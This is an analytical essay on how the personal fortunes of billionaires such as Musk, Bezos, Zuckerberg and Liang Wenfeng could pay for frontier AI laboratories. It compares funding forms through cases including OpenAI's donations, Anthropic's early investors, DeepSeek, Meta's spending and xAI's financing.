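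Tesla's shares fell by about a third in the month after the deal, and in late May Musk gave up the margin loan and promised more equity instead. Nineteen partners, including Ellison and the venture capital firm Sequoia, agreed to supply $7.1 billion. That left Musk to find about $22 billion, or somewhat less because a few large shareholders kept their Twitter stock instead of taking cash.

He got most of it by selling about a tenth of his Tesla shares, for $8.5 billion in April and $6.9 billion in August. The average price was around $880, against $998 on the day he signed, so d was about 12 per cent. It is impossible to say how much of that fall his selling caused. Tesla shares dropped 12 per cent the day after the deal, when investors could guess that he would have to sell, but interest rates were also rising and technology shares were falling generally. Tax at 23.8 per cent would leave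 $11.7 billion of the $15.4 billion, though most of the tax would not have been due until after the purchase closed in October.

Musk also had some money left from sales in late 2021, but he still seems to have been short of cash. The Wall Street Journal later reported that SpaceX, his rocket company, lent him $1 billion around the closing date, and within two weeks he sold almost $4 billion more Tesla stock.

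Dropping the loan turned out well for Musk. Tesla shares closed at $225 on the day he took over Twitter and at $109 two months later, a fall of 52 per cent. On the illustrative terms above, a loan taken out on the day of the takeover would have led to a margin call before the new year.

Elon Musk, then the richest person in the world, needed six months to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and others put up $20 billion of that. Banks could lend $13 billion because Twitter had revenue to pay the interest. A new AI laboratory has no revenue, although its chips have some value as collateral.

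### Bezos and Blue Origin

Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000 and funded almost all of it himself for the next two decades. In 2017 he said he sold about $1 billion of Amazon stock a year to pay for it. He was worth under $80 billion, so this took little more than 1 per cent of his fortune each year, and he did not need loans or partners.

A patient owner can fund a project almost indefinitely by selling shares gradually. If shares rise by a fraction g each year, the owner can sell g/(1 + g) of them at the end of each year without the stake losing value. For illustration, if Amazon's shares rose by 10 per cent a year, that fraction would be 9.1 per cent. A $376 billion fortune, Bloomberg's figure for Bezos in mid-November 2026, would then yield about $38 billion a year before tax and $29 billion after it. He would own fewer shares each year, however, and after ten years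 he would have 39 per cent of his original shares and votes.

Funders of frontier AI cannot be that patient. Blue Origin could spend 25 years on its rockets because the cost of building one was not tripling every year, as the cost of a frontier training run has been. A patron who put $1 billion a year into AI from 2017 would have spent enough by 2023 to pay for GPT-4 many times over, but by 2026 could not have rented the computation for a single frontier run.

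Bezos has since sold faster. In 2024 he sold more than $13 billion of Amazon shares, about 7 per cent of his fortune. Even at that rate, he would need three years to pay for a one-gigawatt cluster, or closer to four after tax.

### How far a fortune can move in a week

V, the value of the shares, is the least stable number in the formula. Burleigh (2025), in *Elon Musk's wealth has soared past $600 billion*, reported that a new valuation of SpaceX, then still a private company, made Musk $168 billion richer overnight in December 2025.

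SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026. The listing raised Musk's fortune from $813 billion to over $1 trillion, making him the first trillionaire, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. His SpaceX stake alone was worth roughly $866 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire* (2026). Within two weeks, a fall in technology shares had taken his fortune back below $1 trillion, as Compton reported in *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026).

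He came close to a trillion dollars again in the autumn, when Bloomberg put his fortune at $977 billion, but by 25 November he had lost $164 billion of that. His fortune on Forbes's live ranking then rose from $816.9 billion on 25 November to $890.4 billion on 1 December, with the later figure coming from Kommersant's *Sergey Brin Overtakes Mark Zuckerberg in Billionaire Ranking* (2026). That six-day gain of $73.5 billion was nearly the price of two one-gigawatt clusters.

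These movements change who belongs on a list of possible patrons. Forbes valued Bezos at $224 billion on 1 March 2026, in the ranking reprinted by The Spokesman-Review (2026). Its estimate had risen to $378 billion by September, according to InternetUA's *Elon Musk Again Tops the Forbes List of the Richest Americans* (2026). In the standard case, his spendable wealth over one year rose from $26 billion to $44 billion, and a cluster that had cost far more than he could afford became just about affordable. Ellison lost about $115 billion, or 40 per cent, in the year to November.

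### Why the money runs out when AI needs it

Many of the richest patrons who could replace ordinary investors will have the least to spend when those investors lose confidence in AI, because the same expectations about AI support both the patrons' share prices and the funding of AI laboratories.

On 5 November 2026, after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, investors expected new limits on building data centres. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 per cent, SpaceX's 9 per cent and Oracle's 6.9 per cent. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world's top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026) puts the day's losses at $79.7 billion for Musk, $15.1 billion for Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and $10.1 billion for Ellison. Together, the three account for more than half of the $185 billion lost by the 500 people on Bloomberg's index.

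Existing debt makes a fall in share prices more damaging. In the standard case, $200 billion of shares yields $23.4 billion, or $13.4 billion after subtracting an existing $10 billion loan against them. If the shares halve in value, those figures drop to $11.7 billion and $1.7 billion. A 50 per cent fall in the shares therefore cuts the owner's spendable wealth by 87 per cent, even before any margin call. If several founders have to sell at once, d rises for all of them.

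However, a slump in AI investment would probably make chips and computing time cheaper, so the remaining money would go further. Some fortunes also have little to do with AI. Warren Buffett's comes from Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate with large insurance and railway businesses, and the Walton family's from the supermarket chain Walmart. A patron who had sold technology shares near their peak and kept the cash would be better placed than Buffett or the Waltons.

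### Bezos and Dario Amodei compared

The standard case treats every fortune alike, but people differ greatly in how quickly they can get at their money. Bezos has had decades to arrange his affairs, and his shares are among the most heavily traded in the world. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and went public on 19 November 2026.

The estimate for Bezos treats his entire $376 billion fortune as Amazon stock. Because Amazon shares trade heavily, it assumes that selling 10 per cent of his stake over a year would lower the price by 5 per cent. Florida would not tax the sales, which would leave $27.2 billion after federal tax. Loans on the standard terms would add $19.3 billion, bringing the total to $46.5 billion. He could then afford the cluster, but only with a margin loan one and a half times the size of the one Musk planned in 2022, and with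 nothing set aside for Blue Origin. Without the loan, he would be more than $10 billion short.

Amodei and the other six co-founders were each worth about $20 billion on paper the day after Anthropic's IPO, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO, leaving around $176 million after tax in California. That is less than 1 per cent of each fortune and not quite enough to pay for a model near the frontier.

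Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) gives the lock-up terms, based on the company's prospectus. The founders may sell 29 per cent of their shares about 180 days after the debut, around May 2027. At the 20 November share price of $85, the shares Amodei could sell then would be worth $5.8 billion. But the seven founders could be selling $41 billion of shares at about the same time, which could lower the price. If it fell by 20 per cent, he would have $2.9 billion after Californian tax, enough for a model near the frontier or one of the cheaper frontier runs.

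*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that all seven founders, including Amodei, have pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, although the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. If Amodei kept the pledge and sold only the remaining fifth, he would raise about $2 billion. Large sales could also end the founders' voting majority, since together they hold only 50.1 per cent of the votes.

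### The candidates in tiers

The world's more than 3,300 billionaires hold a total of $19.7 trillion, according to a UBS report covered in CNN Business Arabic's *The Number of Billionaires in the World in 2026* (2026). The average fortune is about $6 billion, which yields $0.7 billion in cash in the standard case. Nearly all billionaires have too little to fund any frontier project.

The tiers below apply the standard one-year case to fortunes from Bloomberg's index, mostly as of 12 November 2026. The two lowest rows are estimates for Americans only.

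| Spendable in one year | Fortune | Who |
|---|---|---|
| $104 billion | $891 billion | Elon Musk |
| $44 billion | $376 billion | Jeff Bezos |
| $25 billion to $30 billion | $214 billion to $259 billion | Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg, Michael Dell |
| $18 billion to $22 billion | $150 billion to $184 billion | Steve Ballmer, Larry Ellison, Warren Buffett, Jim and Rob Walton, Jensen Huang |
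| $5 billion to $18 billion | $43 billion to $150 billion | About 20 people |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | $17 billion to $43 billion | About 40 people |

Musk's figure needs the most caution. To reach it he would have to borrow over $40 billion and sell $89 billion of shares in a year, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its flotation. No one has tested whether the market would absorb those sales or banks would lend that much. Under harsher assumptions, using the lower figure of $813 billion for his fortune, no loans and a 25 per cent fall in the share price, he would still raise $46 billion in a year and $139 billion in three.

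People who got rich from AI laboratories rank lower among billionaires than their influence might suggest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has $25.5 billion, mostly from just under 3 per cent of the company, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman, Worth $25.5 Billion, Enters the Forbes Top 50* (2026). OpenAI is not yet listed, so he can sell his shares only when the company or a private buyer allows it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns no shares in it directly and is worth $3.3 billion, which would cover about three and a half weeks of the company's compute spending for 2026.

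Family fortunes can be larger than the individual ones in the table. In late 2025 Bloomberg valued the Waltons' combined fortune at about $513 billion and that of the Al Nahyans, Abu Dhabi's ruling family, at about $336 billion. In the standard case the Waltons could raise $60 billion in a year, and the Al Nahyans could raise $47 billion, partly because the United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax. But several Waltons would have to agree, so they are more like a group of investors than a single patron. A ruling family's private wealth is hard to distinguish from the state's, and a ruler who directs a sovereign wealth fund is spending money that belongs, at least formally, to the country.

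### How many could pay alone

The Forbes 400 ranking of the richest Americans gives a rough count of who could pay for the cheaper items on the price list. The cut-off in September 2026 was $4.4 billion, Brockman came 45th with $25.5 billion, and six of Anthropic's founders shared 75th place with $15.5 billion each. The counts below are interpolated between those ranks and the top of the list. They cover only Americans, so the worldwide numbers are higher.

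A model near the frontier costs between $0.2 billion and $2 billion, and paying for it within a year takes a fortune of between $1.7 billion and $17 billion. All of the 400 richest Americans could pay the lower price, and about 70 could pay the higher one. A frontier training run on rented chips costs between $1 billion and $5 billion, which takes a fortune of between $8.5 billion and $43 billion. About 165 of the 400 could pay for the cheapest run, and about 30 could pay for the most expensive.

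Far fewer people could pay for a one-gigawatt cluster. Paying within a year would take a fortune of $325 billion to $376 billion, which only Musk and Bezos have, and Bezos is right at the threshold for the upper price. Spreading the payments over the two years of construction would lower the requirement to between $211 billion and $244 billion. On Bloomberg's November figures, Page could then pay the upper price as well, and Brin, Zuckerberg and Dell could pay the lower one. All four are so close to the limit that a bad week in the market could rule them out.

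Funding a full laboratory for three years would cost $120 billion to $150 billion and require a fortune of about $490 billion to $615 billion. Only Musk has that much. In the harsher case, he could pay $120 billion but not $150 billion. Funding only the research would cost $60 billion to $75 billion. Bezos could afford that too, and Page might just reach the lower figure.

All of this assumes that the laboratory stays at its 2026 size. If its compute spending tripled each year, the bill would be $520 billion, and paying it would take a fortune of about $2.1 trillion, more than twice what anyone has.

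## Choosing how to put the money in

Even the richest patron would need other people's money to keep up with a laboratory that triples its spending every year. Whether others contribute depends partly on how the patron puts in the first billion. Donors to a charity get no shares, and minority investors get few votes. Someone who controls a large company can spend its money without selling anything. Other patrons have paid for whole laboratories themselves, or bought chips and let start-ups use them.

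### A gift to a non-profit

OpenAI began as a charity. A lawsuit later made its founders' emails public. In the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, from May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

The two men launched OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In the launch announcement, OpenAI said its funders had committed $1 billion, and named Musk, Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Peter Thiel among them. OpenAI expected to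 spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of roughly $135 million, or 13.5 per cent of the $1 billion pledged. If Musk had covered whatever the other donors didn't give, as his email promised, he would have paid around $900 million.

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, puts his gifts at about $38 million. That includes quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, enough for only five quarterly payments, which fits with his stopping in 2017. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* gives $44 million. By either figure, he paid less than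 a twentieth of the amount announced.

Musk could probably have paid far more. Forbes put his fortune at $13.9 billion in March 2017, which in the standard case would have yielded $1.6 billion in a year, before allowing for his existing loans.

### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and found that they needed much more compute than expected. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that year in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In June Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year.

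Donations could have covered that. But Sutskever also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, would take up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, and did not believe a charity could raise that much.

That autumn they discussed setting up a for-profit company and fell out over who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. His email of 13 September largely supports this. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly and his influence to settle at about 25 per cent on a board of 16. A week later Brockman and Sutskever told him that his terms gave him a path to absolute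 control over AGI. Musk replied within minutes that he would give no more money until they committed to staying with the non-profit. Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so its posts present its side of the dispute. The FindLaw order draws on more of the record and is less flattering to OpenAI. It describes Musk as insisting throughout that OpenAI remain a philanthropic endeavour. It also quotes Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie".

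In early 2018 Musk endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which could pay for it. The team didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board on 20 February. In December 2018 he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He kept paying for the office until September 2020.

OpenAI raised billions by offering investors a return. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the charity, where investors could earn profits up to a cap. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft invested that July.

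| Date | Who paid | Amount | Most they could get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 onwards | Donors | About $135 million | Nothing |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | Microsoft | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion | No cap |

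Microsoft's first investment was seven times the donors' total contributions. The cap on Microsoft's return fell from 20 times its investment in 2019 to six times in 2021 and 2023, presumably because OpenAI looked less risky by then. OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The original non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The 2026 round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, the source for the round's other figures.

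Musk has no stake in any of this. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and he turned them down. While he was giving, he had a board seat and could threaten to stop, but that threat lost much of its force once Hoffman was willing to pay the salaries. At $135 million, the gift was an extremely effective way to start a rival to Google, but it failed if the goal was a lasting non-profit that shared its technology openly.

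### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI had taken charitable gifts and used them to build a business. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to throw out the claims before trial. It argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, that Musk had never tied his gifts to a specific purpose, and that he had in any case given up his interest by paying indirectly, first through another charity and then through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund owns the money once it is given, and the donor advises on where to send it.

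The judge refused in January 2026. She held that California law lets the person who sets up a charitable trust sue to enforce it, and left the dispute about purpose for a trial.

On the eve of the trial, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and OpenAI returned to non-profit status. Only two of his original 26 claims went to trial.

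On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form dealt only with the time limit, so the jurors did not rule on the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and higher courts mostly review questions of law.

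Musk has lost, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI broke its commitments to its donors. A patron who wants a gift used for its intended purpose should write the conditions down and act quickly if the recipient breaks them. In a case described in the judge's order, the L.B. Research and Education Foundation paid for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, on written terms that would send the money to another medical school if the university did not meet its conditions. A California court let the foundation sue over its claim that the university had hired someone unqualified. An AI donor could similarly require a laboratory to pass the money to another charity if the laboratory moves its staff or technology into a business.

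Gifts work better for projects that don't have to match frontier spending. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014 and in 2018 committed another $125 million over three years. That was nearly as much as all of OpenAI's donors gave, and it supported a research institute that had no investors.

### A minority stake

Several of Anthropic's early investors were worried about the dangers of AI and bought shares instead of donating. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it raised $124 million that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. About $500 million of that came from FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research.

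These two rounds brought in $704 million, five times what OpenAI received in donations. Anthropic did not have to change its structure to raise more, whereas OpenAI had to create a new kind of company before Microsoft could buy a stake. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic within a year of the FTX round, and in September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Each new investor could see what share of the company its money would buy.

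The investors got little control. FTX's shares carried no votes. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the right to choose a growing number of directors. Tallinn and Moskovitz could offer advice and decline to invest again, but they could not have stopped Anthropic from building a particular model.

Their share also shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to other people. Suppose an investor buys 5 per cent of a laboratory and then sits out five rounds. If each round's new shares make up 10 per cent of the company, the stake falls to 5 × 0.9⁵, or just under 3 per cent. To keep the full 5 per cent, the investor would have to buy a twentieth of every round. A twentieth of the $13 billion Anthropic raised in September 2025 is $650 million, more than five times the entire round that Tallinn led.

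FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it turned out that Bankman-Fried had been spending its customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Anthropic had already received the $500 million, so the managers of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares to repay the customers. They sold about two-thirds in March 2024 for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state investment company as the largest buyer, and the rest over the following months for about $450 million. Together, the sales brought in 2.7 times the purchase price in two years. But eighteen months after the first sale, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, ten times the value at which the managers had sold.

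The laboratory was unharmed, which is a point in favour of this form. If Bankman-Fried had promised to pay Anthropic's costs each year, his arrest would have left the company looking for money at short notice. Because he had paid in full for shares, the shares could be sold without taking anything from Anthropic. But neither the patron nor the laboratory has much say over who owns the shares after a bankruptcy.

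An individual who wants to support a project that others already like can invest alongside them at almost any scale. Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's 2026 round, and other investors supplied the rest. But the patron depends on those other investors, and if they are eager, the patron's money will probably replace money they would have invested anyway.

### A laboratory that one person pays for

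Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. In the years before, the fund had spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first AI cluster and then about 1 billion yuan, around $150 million, on a second with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek could start with a large cluster that High-Flyer had bought for other work. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was US restrictions on chip exports and had never been money.

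A hedge fund is an unusually good source of cash for a patron because its fees are paid in cash, not shares. For example, a fund with 60 billion yuan might charge 1 per cent a year plus a fifth of any gains. If its investments rise by 20 per cent, it collects 3 billion yuan, or about $440 million, before paying staff and tax. In a year with no gains, it collects only 600 million yuan. A laboratory that relies on such a fund must be able to survive a bad year in the markets.

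DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 for a strong model with a low reported training cost, took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including around 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. People had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round, but Liang led it himself by putting in the largest share. He told investors that DeepSeek would do only what made its models more intelligent. The largest outside backers were the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

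A second round followed within months. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts it at nearly $16 billion and says powerful state-backed institutions joined. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names China Mobile and China Telecom among them, and says the new investors together hold 17.3 per cent through a partnership. In earlier reports, the target rose from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion and then to about 105.5 billion because so many investors wanted to take part.

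Liang still controls DeepSeek and probably still owns a majority of it, but he no longer provides most of its funding. Company records in early 2025 gave him about 84 per cent. The June round created new shares equal to an eighth of the company, and Liang bought two-fifths of them for 20 billion yuan. If nothing else changed, he held 78.5 per cent after that round and holds about 65 per cent now. The two rounds together raised roughly 155 billion yuan, of which his known contribution is 13 per cent.

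Jeff Bezos brought in other investors much sooner. His company Project Prometheus, now called Prometheus, started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion and is building AI to help engineers design and make physical products. It raised another $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of about $41 billion. *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock as investors. According to *Bezos's AI Startup Prometheus Completes $12 Billion Financing* (Yang), Bezos said he put a lot of his own money into the first round and also took part in the second. He has not said how much he invested.

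This makes it impossible to say how far Prometheus depends on him, but he could have funded it without the banks. Bezos's fortune would yield an estimated $46.5 billion in a year, and the two rounds total $18.2 billion. Outside investors reduce his risk and leave him money for Blue Origin. They also put a market price on the company, which helps it recruit people who expect part of their pay in shares. He runs Prometheus with Vik Bajaj, a scientist who co-founded Verily, Alphabet's health research company. Because Prometheus is private, it does not have to publish how its votes are divided.

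Prometheus had raised $18.2 billion and had about 150 employees in June, which works out to over $120 million per employee. Bezos said much of the new money would go on compute. The $18.2 billion would buy a little under half of a one-gigawatt cluster. That may well be enough for engineering software, but it would not pay for a laboratory the size of OpenAI.

A patron who starts a laboratory can begin without persuading anyone and can keep control for longer than a donor or minority investor. But until others join, the laboratory depends on one person's money and attention. DeepSeek's outside funding rounds suggest that even a patient and frugal owner eventually wants help with the cost. In May 2026, Bezos's rocket company was considering outside funding for the first time after a quarter of a century.

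### Spending a controlled company's money

Mark Zuckerberg's 12 per cent stake in Meta carries around 60 per cent of the votes. The company's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect between $115 billion and $135 billion for that year, mostly to support AI. He could raise perhaps $25 billion to $30 billion in a year by selling some of his shares and borrowing against others. Through Meta he directs over four times as much without giving up any votes.

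If Meta spent $125 billion and got nothing for it, shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg would bear $110 billion of the loss. They regularly propose giving every Meta share one vote, but his votes defeat the proposal.

Tax widens the gap between a company's money and a founder's. Meta can deduct the cost of its chips from its taxable profits. A founder who wants to spend $1 billion of personal money first has to sell $1.31 billion of shares and pay federal tax on the gain.

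Other investors will also lend to a profitable company on terms they would not give a new laboratory. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl agreed to take 80 per cent of the Hyperion data centre in a $27 billion deal, while Meta kept 20 per cent and agreed to rent the site. Lenders were relying on Meta's rent, which comes from an advertising business that generated about $116 billion in operating cash flow in 2025.

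Zuckerberg had already tried something similar with virtual reality. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut its staff by a fifth and limit spending on Reality Labs to $5 billion a year. That week Meta forecast still higher costs, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. The company cut 11,000 jobs in November and announced 10,000 more cuts the next March, but Reality Labs lost more in 2023 than in 2022.

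The episode fits both views of founder control described earlier. Zuckerberg kept backing a plan that investors disliked, and they bore most of the cost. But they did influence him, since the job cuts were much like those Gerstner had asked for. A founder with control still cares about the share price, because it determines the founder's own wealth and the value of the staff's share-based pay. When Meta raised its spending forecast in October 2025, its shares fell 11 per cent in a day and Zuckerberg lost more than $25 billion on paper, close to the most he could have personally spent on AI in a year.

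American courts seldom interfere with how much a company spends on its own business, though they look harder at deals when the controller is also on the other side. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to use the profits to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made his company pay out $19 million, but it would not stop him building the huge new plant he wanted the money for. A controller who presents AI as a business plan is therefore much safer legally than one who calls it a gift to humanity.

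Very few people have this option, and they are not necessarily the richest. Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon and cannot outvote its other shareholders, which may be one reason Prometheus is a separate company. Jensen Huang owns an even smaller share of Nvidia. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet only if they vote together. Larry Ellison owns about 40 per cent of Oracle, enough to control it in practice. Musk has used his companies to pay for xAI on a large scale.

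### Buying chips for other people

In June 2023 chips were so scarce that start-ups with money could not always rent enough of them. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross set up Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100 chips, for the start-ups they had invested in. They said it could train the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, then Meta's best language model, in about ten days.

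Press estimates put the cluster's cost at around $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price of the large H100 campus, it would be $126 million. Young companies could use the cluster for a short time without signing a long contract, then raise money from other investors based on what they had built. The outside money therefore goes to the companies using the chips, not to the patron's own project. Andreessen Horowitz, a much larger venture capital firm, later gathered chips for its start-ups in a similar way.

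The cluster's owner decides who gets time on it and can withdraw that time, but has no direct say in what a start-up does with the model afterwards. An owner who also holds shares in the start-up has slightly more influence, though no more than any other minority shareholder.

A cluster like this loses value quickly. If hardware keeps 72 per cent of its value after a year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, Andromeda would have lost about $35 million in its first year. It could supply 22 million chip-hours in that time, which would bring in $33 million at $1.50 an hour or $66 million at $3.00, before electricity and staff costs. The patron could therefore lose money at the lower price even if the chips were never idle. The point is to charge start-ups less than the market price, which makes a loss more likely unless their shares do well.

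Andromeda was also far too small for frontier training within a couple of years. GPT-4's training run, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken eight months on it at 40 per cent of peak speed. Grok 4's would have taken almost 16 years. Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025.

### What the same fortune buys in each form

A patron in Texas might, for example, hold $5 billion of shares that cost almost nothing to acquire. This illustration ignores any fall in the price as the patron sells the shares.

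If the patron gives the shares to a non-profit laboratory, the laboratory can sell them and keep nearly all of the $5 billion. A patron who sells the shares first would have $3.8 billion left after federal tax, enough to buy about 4 per cent of DeepSeek at its November 2026 valuation. In a new laboratory, the $3.8 billion would pay for a frontier training run on rented chips, with very little left for experiments and staff. If the patron spent it on chips and a building for them instead, it would provide about 150,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

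Suppose instead that the $5 billion is the most the patron is willing to lose through a 12 per cent stake in a company they control. The company could then risk almost $42 billion, enough for a one-gigawatt cluster, without the patron selling any shares.

The other forms need either a cheaper project or willing partners. The table shows where each one might fit, using the late 2026 price list and the sums from the cases above.

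| Form | What it has carried | Control for the patron | How it tends to fail | Project it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a non-profit | About $135 million at OpenAI | Influence while the gifts continue | Costs outgrow donations, and the charity turns to investors | A research institute or a laboratory's first years, up to a few hundred million dollars |
| Minority stake | $500 million from FTX at Anthropic | Little or none | The stake shrinks, or the patron has to sell at a bad time | Any size, if others will pay for the rest |
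| One person's laboratory | About $3 billion from Liang in one round | Nearly complete at first | The patron's cash or interest runs out before others join | A model near the frontier or a single frontier run, $0.2 billion to $5 billion |
| Controlled company | $72 billion in a year at Meta | Complete, within legal limits | Other shareholders bear most of a bad decision, and the share price falls | A cluster or a full laboratory, $38 billion and up |
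| Chips for others | $100 million to $126 million at Andromeda | Choice of who uses them | The chips lose value faster than they earn it | Start-ups and smaller models, up to about $1 billion |

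## The fullest test so far: Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, less than five months after he bought Twitter. By September 2026 the business, now part of SpaceX, had spent nearly $60 billion on chips, buildings and power supply. No other patron has started a laboratory and taken it to that size, but other people supplied most of the money. The table lists the main sums but has no column for Musk's own contribution, because neither he nor his companies have published it.

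| When | Shareholders | Lenders and lessors | Musk's other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.75 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | $12 billion | – | – |
| July 2025 | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion from SpaceX |
| 2025 onwards | – | $20.2 billion in lease payments, spread over several years | – |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | – | $2 billion from Tesla |
| March 2026 | – | $20 billion, partly to replace older debt | – |
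| June 2026 | $75 billion | – | – |

### Who paid before the SpaceX merger

In December 2023 xAI told US regulators that it wanted to raise $1 billion by selling shares and had raised $135 million so far. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of the prospectus it first filed in May 2026, combines the accounts of SpaceX, xAI and X (formerly Twitter) from 2023 onward. The accounts for 2023 include $750 million of new preferred shares, which are repaid before ordinary shares, at about $1 each. These were almost certainly xAI's, because SpaceX's own shares cost far more than $1.

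Outside investors took over the funding in 2024. xAI raised $6 billion in May and another $6 billion in December from venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, asset managers such as Fidelity, Gulf sovereign wealth funds, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Together, the two rounds raised more than twice the AI business's capital expenditure that year, which was $5.6 billion.

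In July 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion and raised another $5 billion by selling shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy $2 billion of the shares. Some of the debt carried interest of about 12.5 per cent, while the US government was paying a little over 4 per cent on its ten-year debt, so lenders clearly thought xAI might fail to repay them.

xAI also leased chips. Under three leases with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, it must pay a total of $20.2 billion. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reported that SpaceX treats some of these deals as "failed sale-leaseback" arrangements. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If it keeps control of the equipment, accountants treat the deal as a loan.

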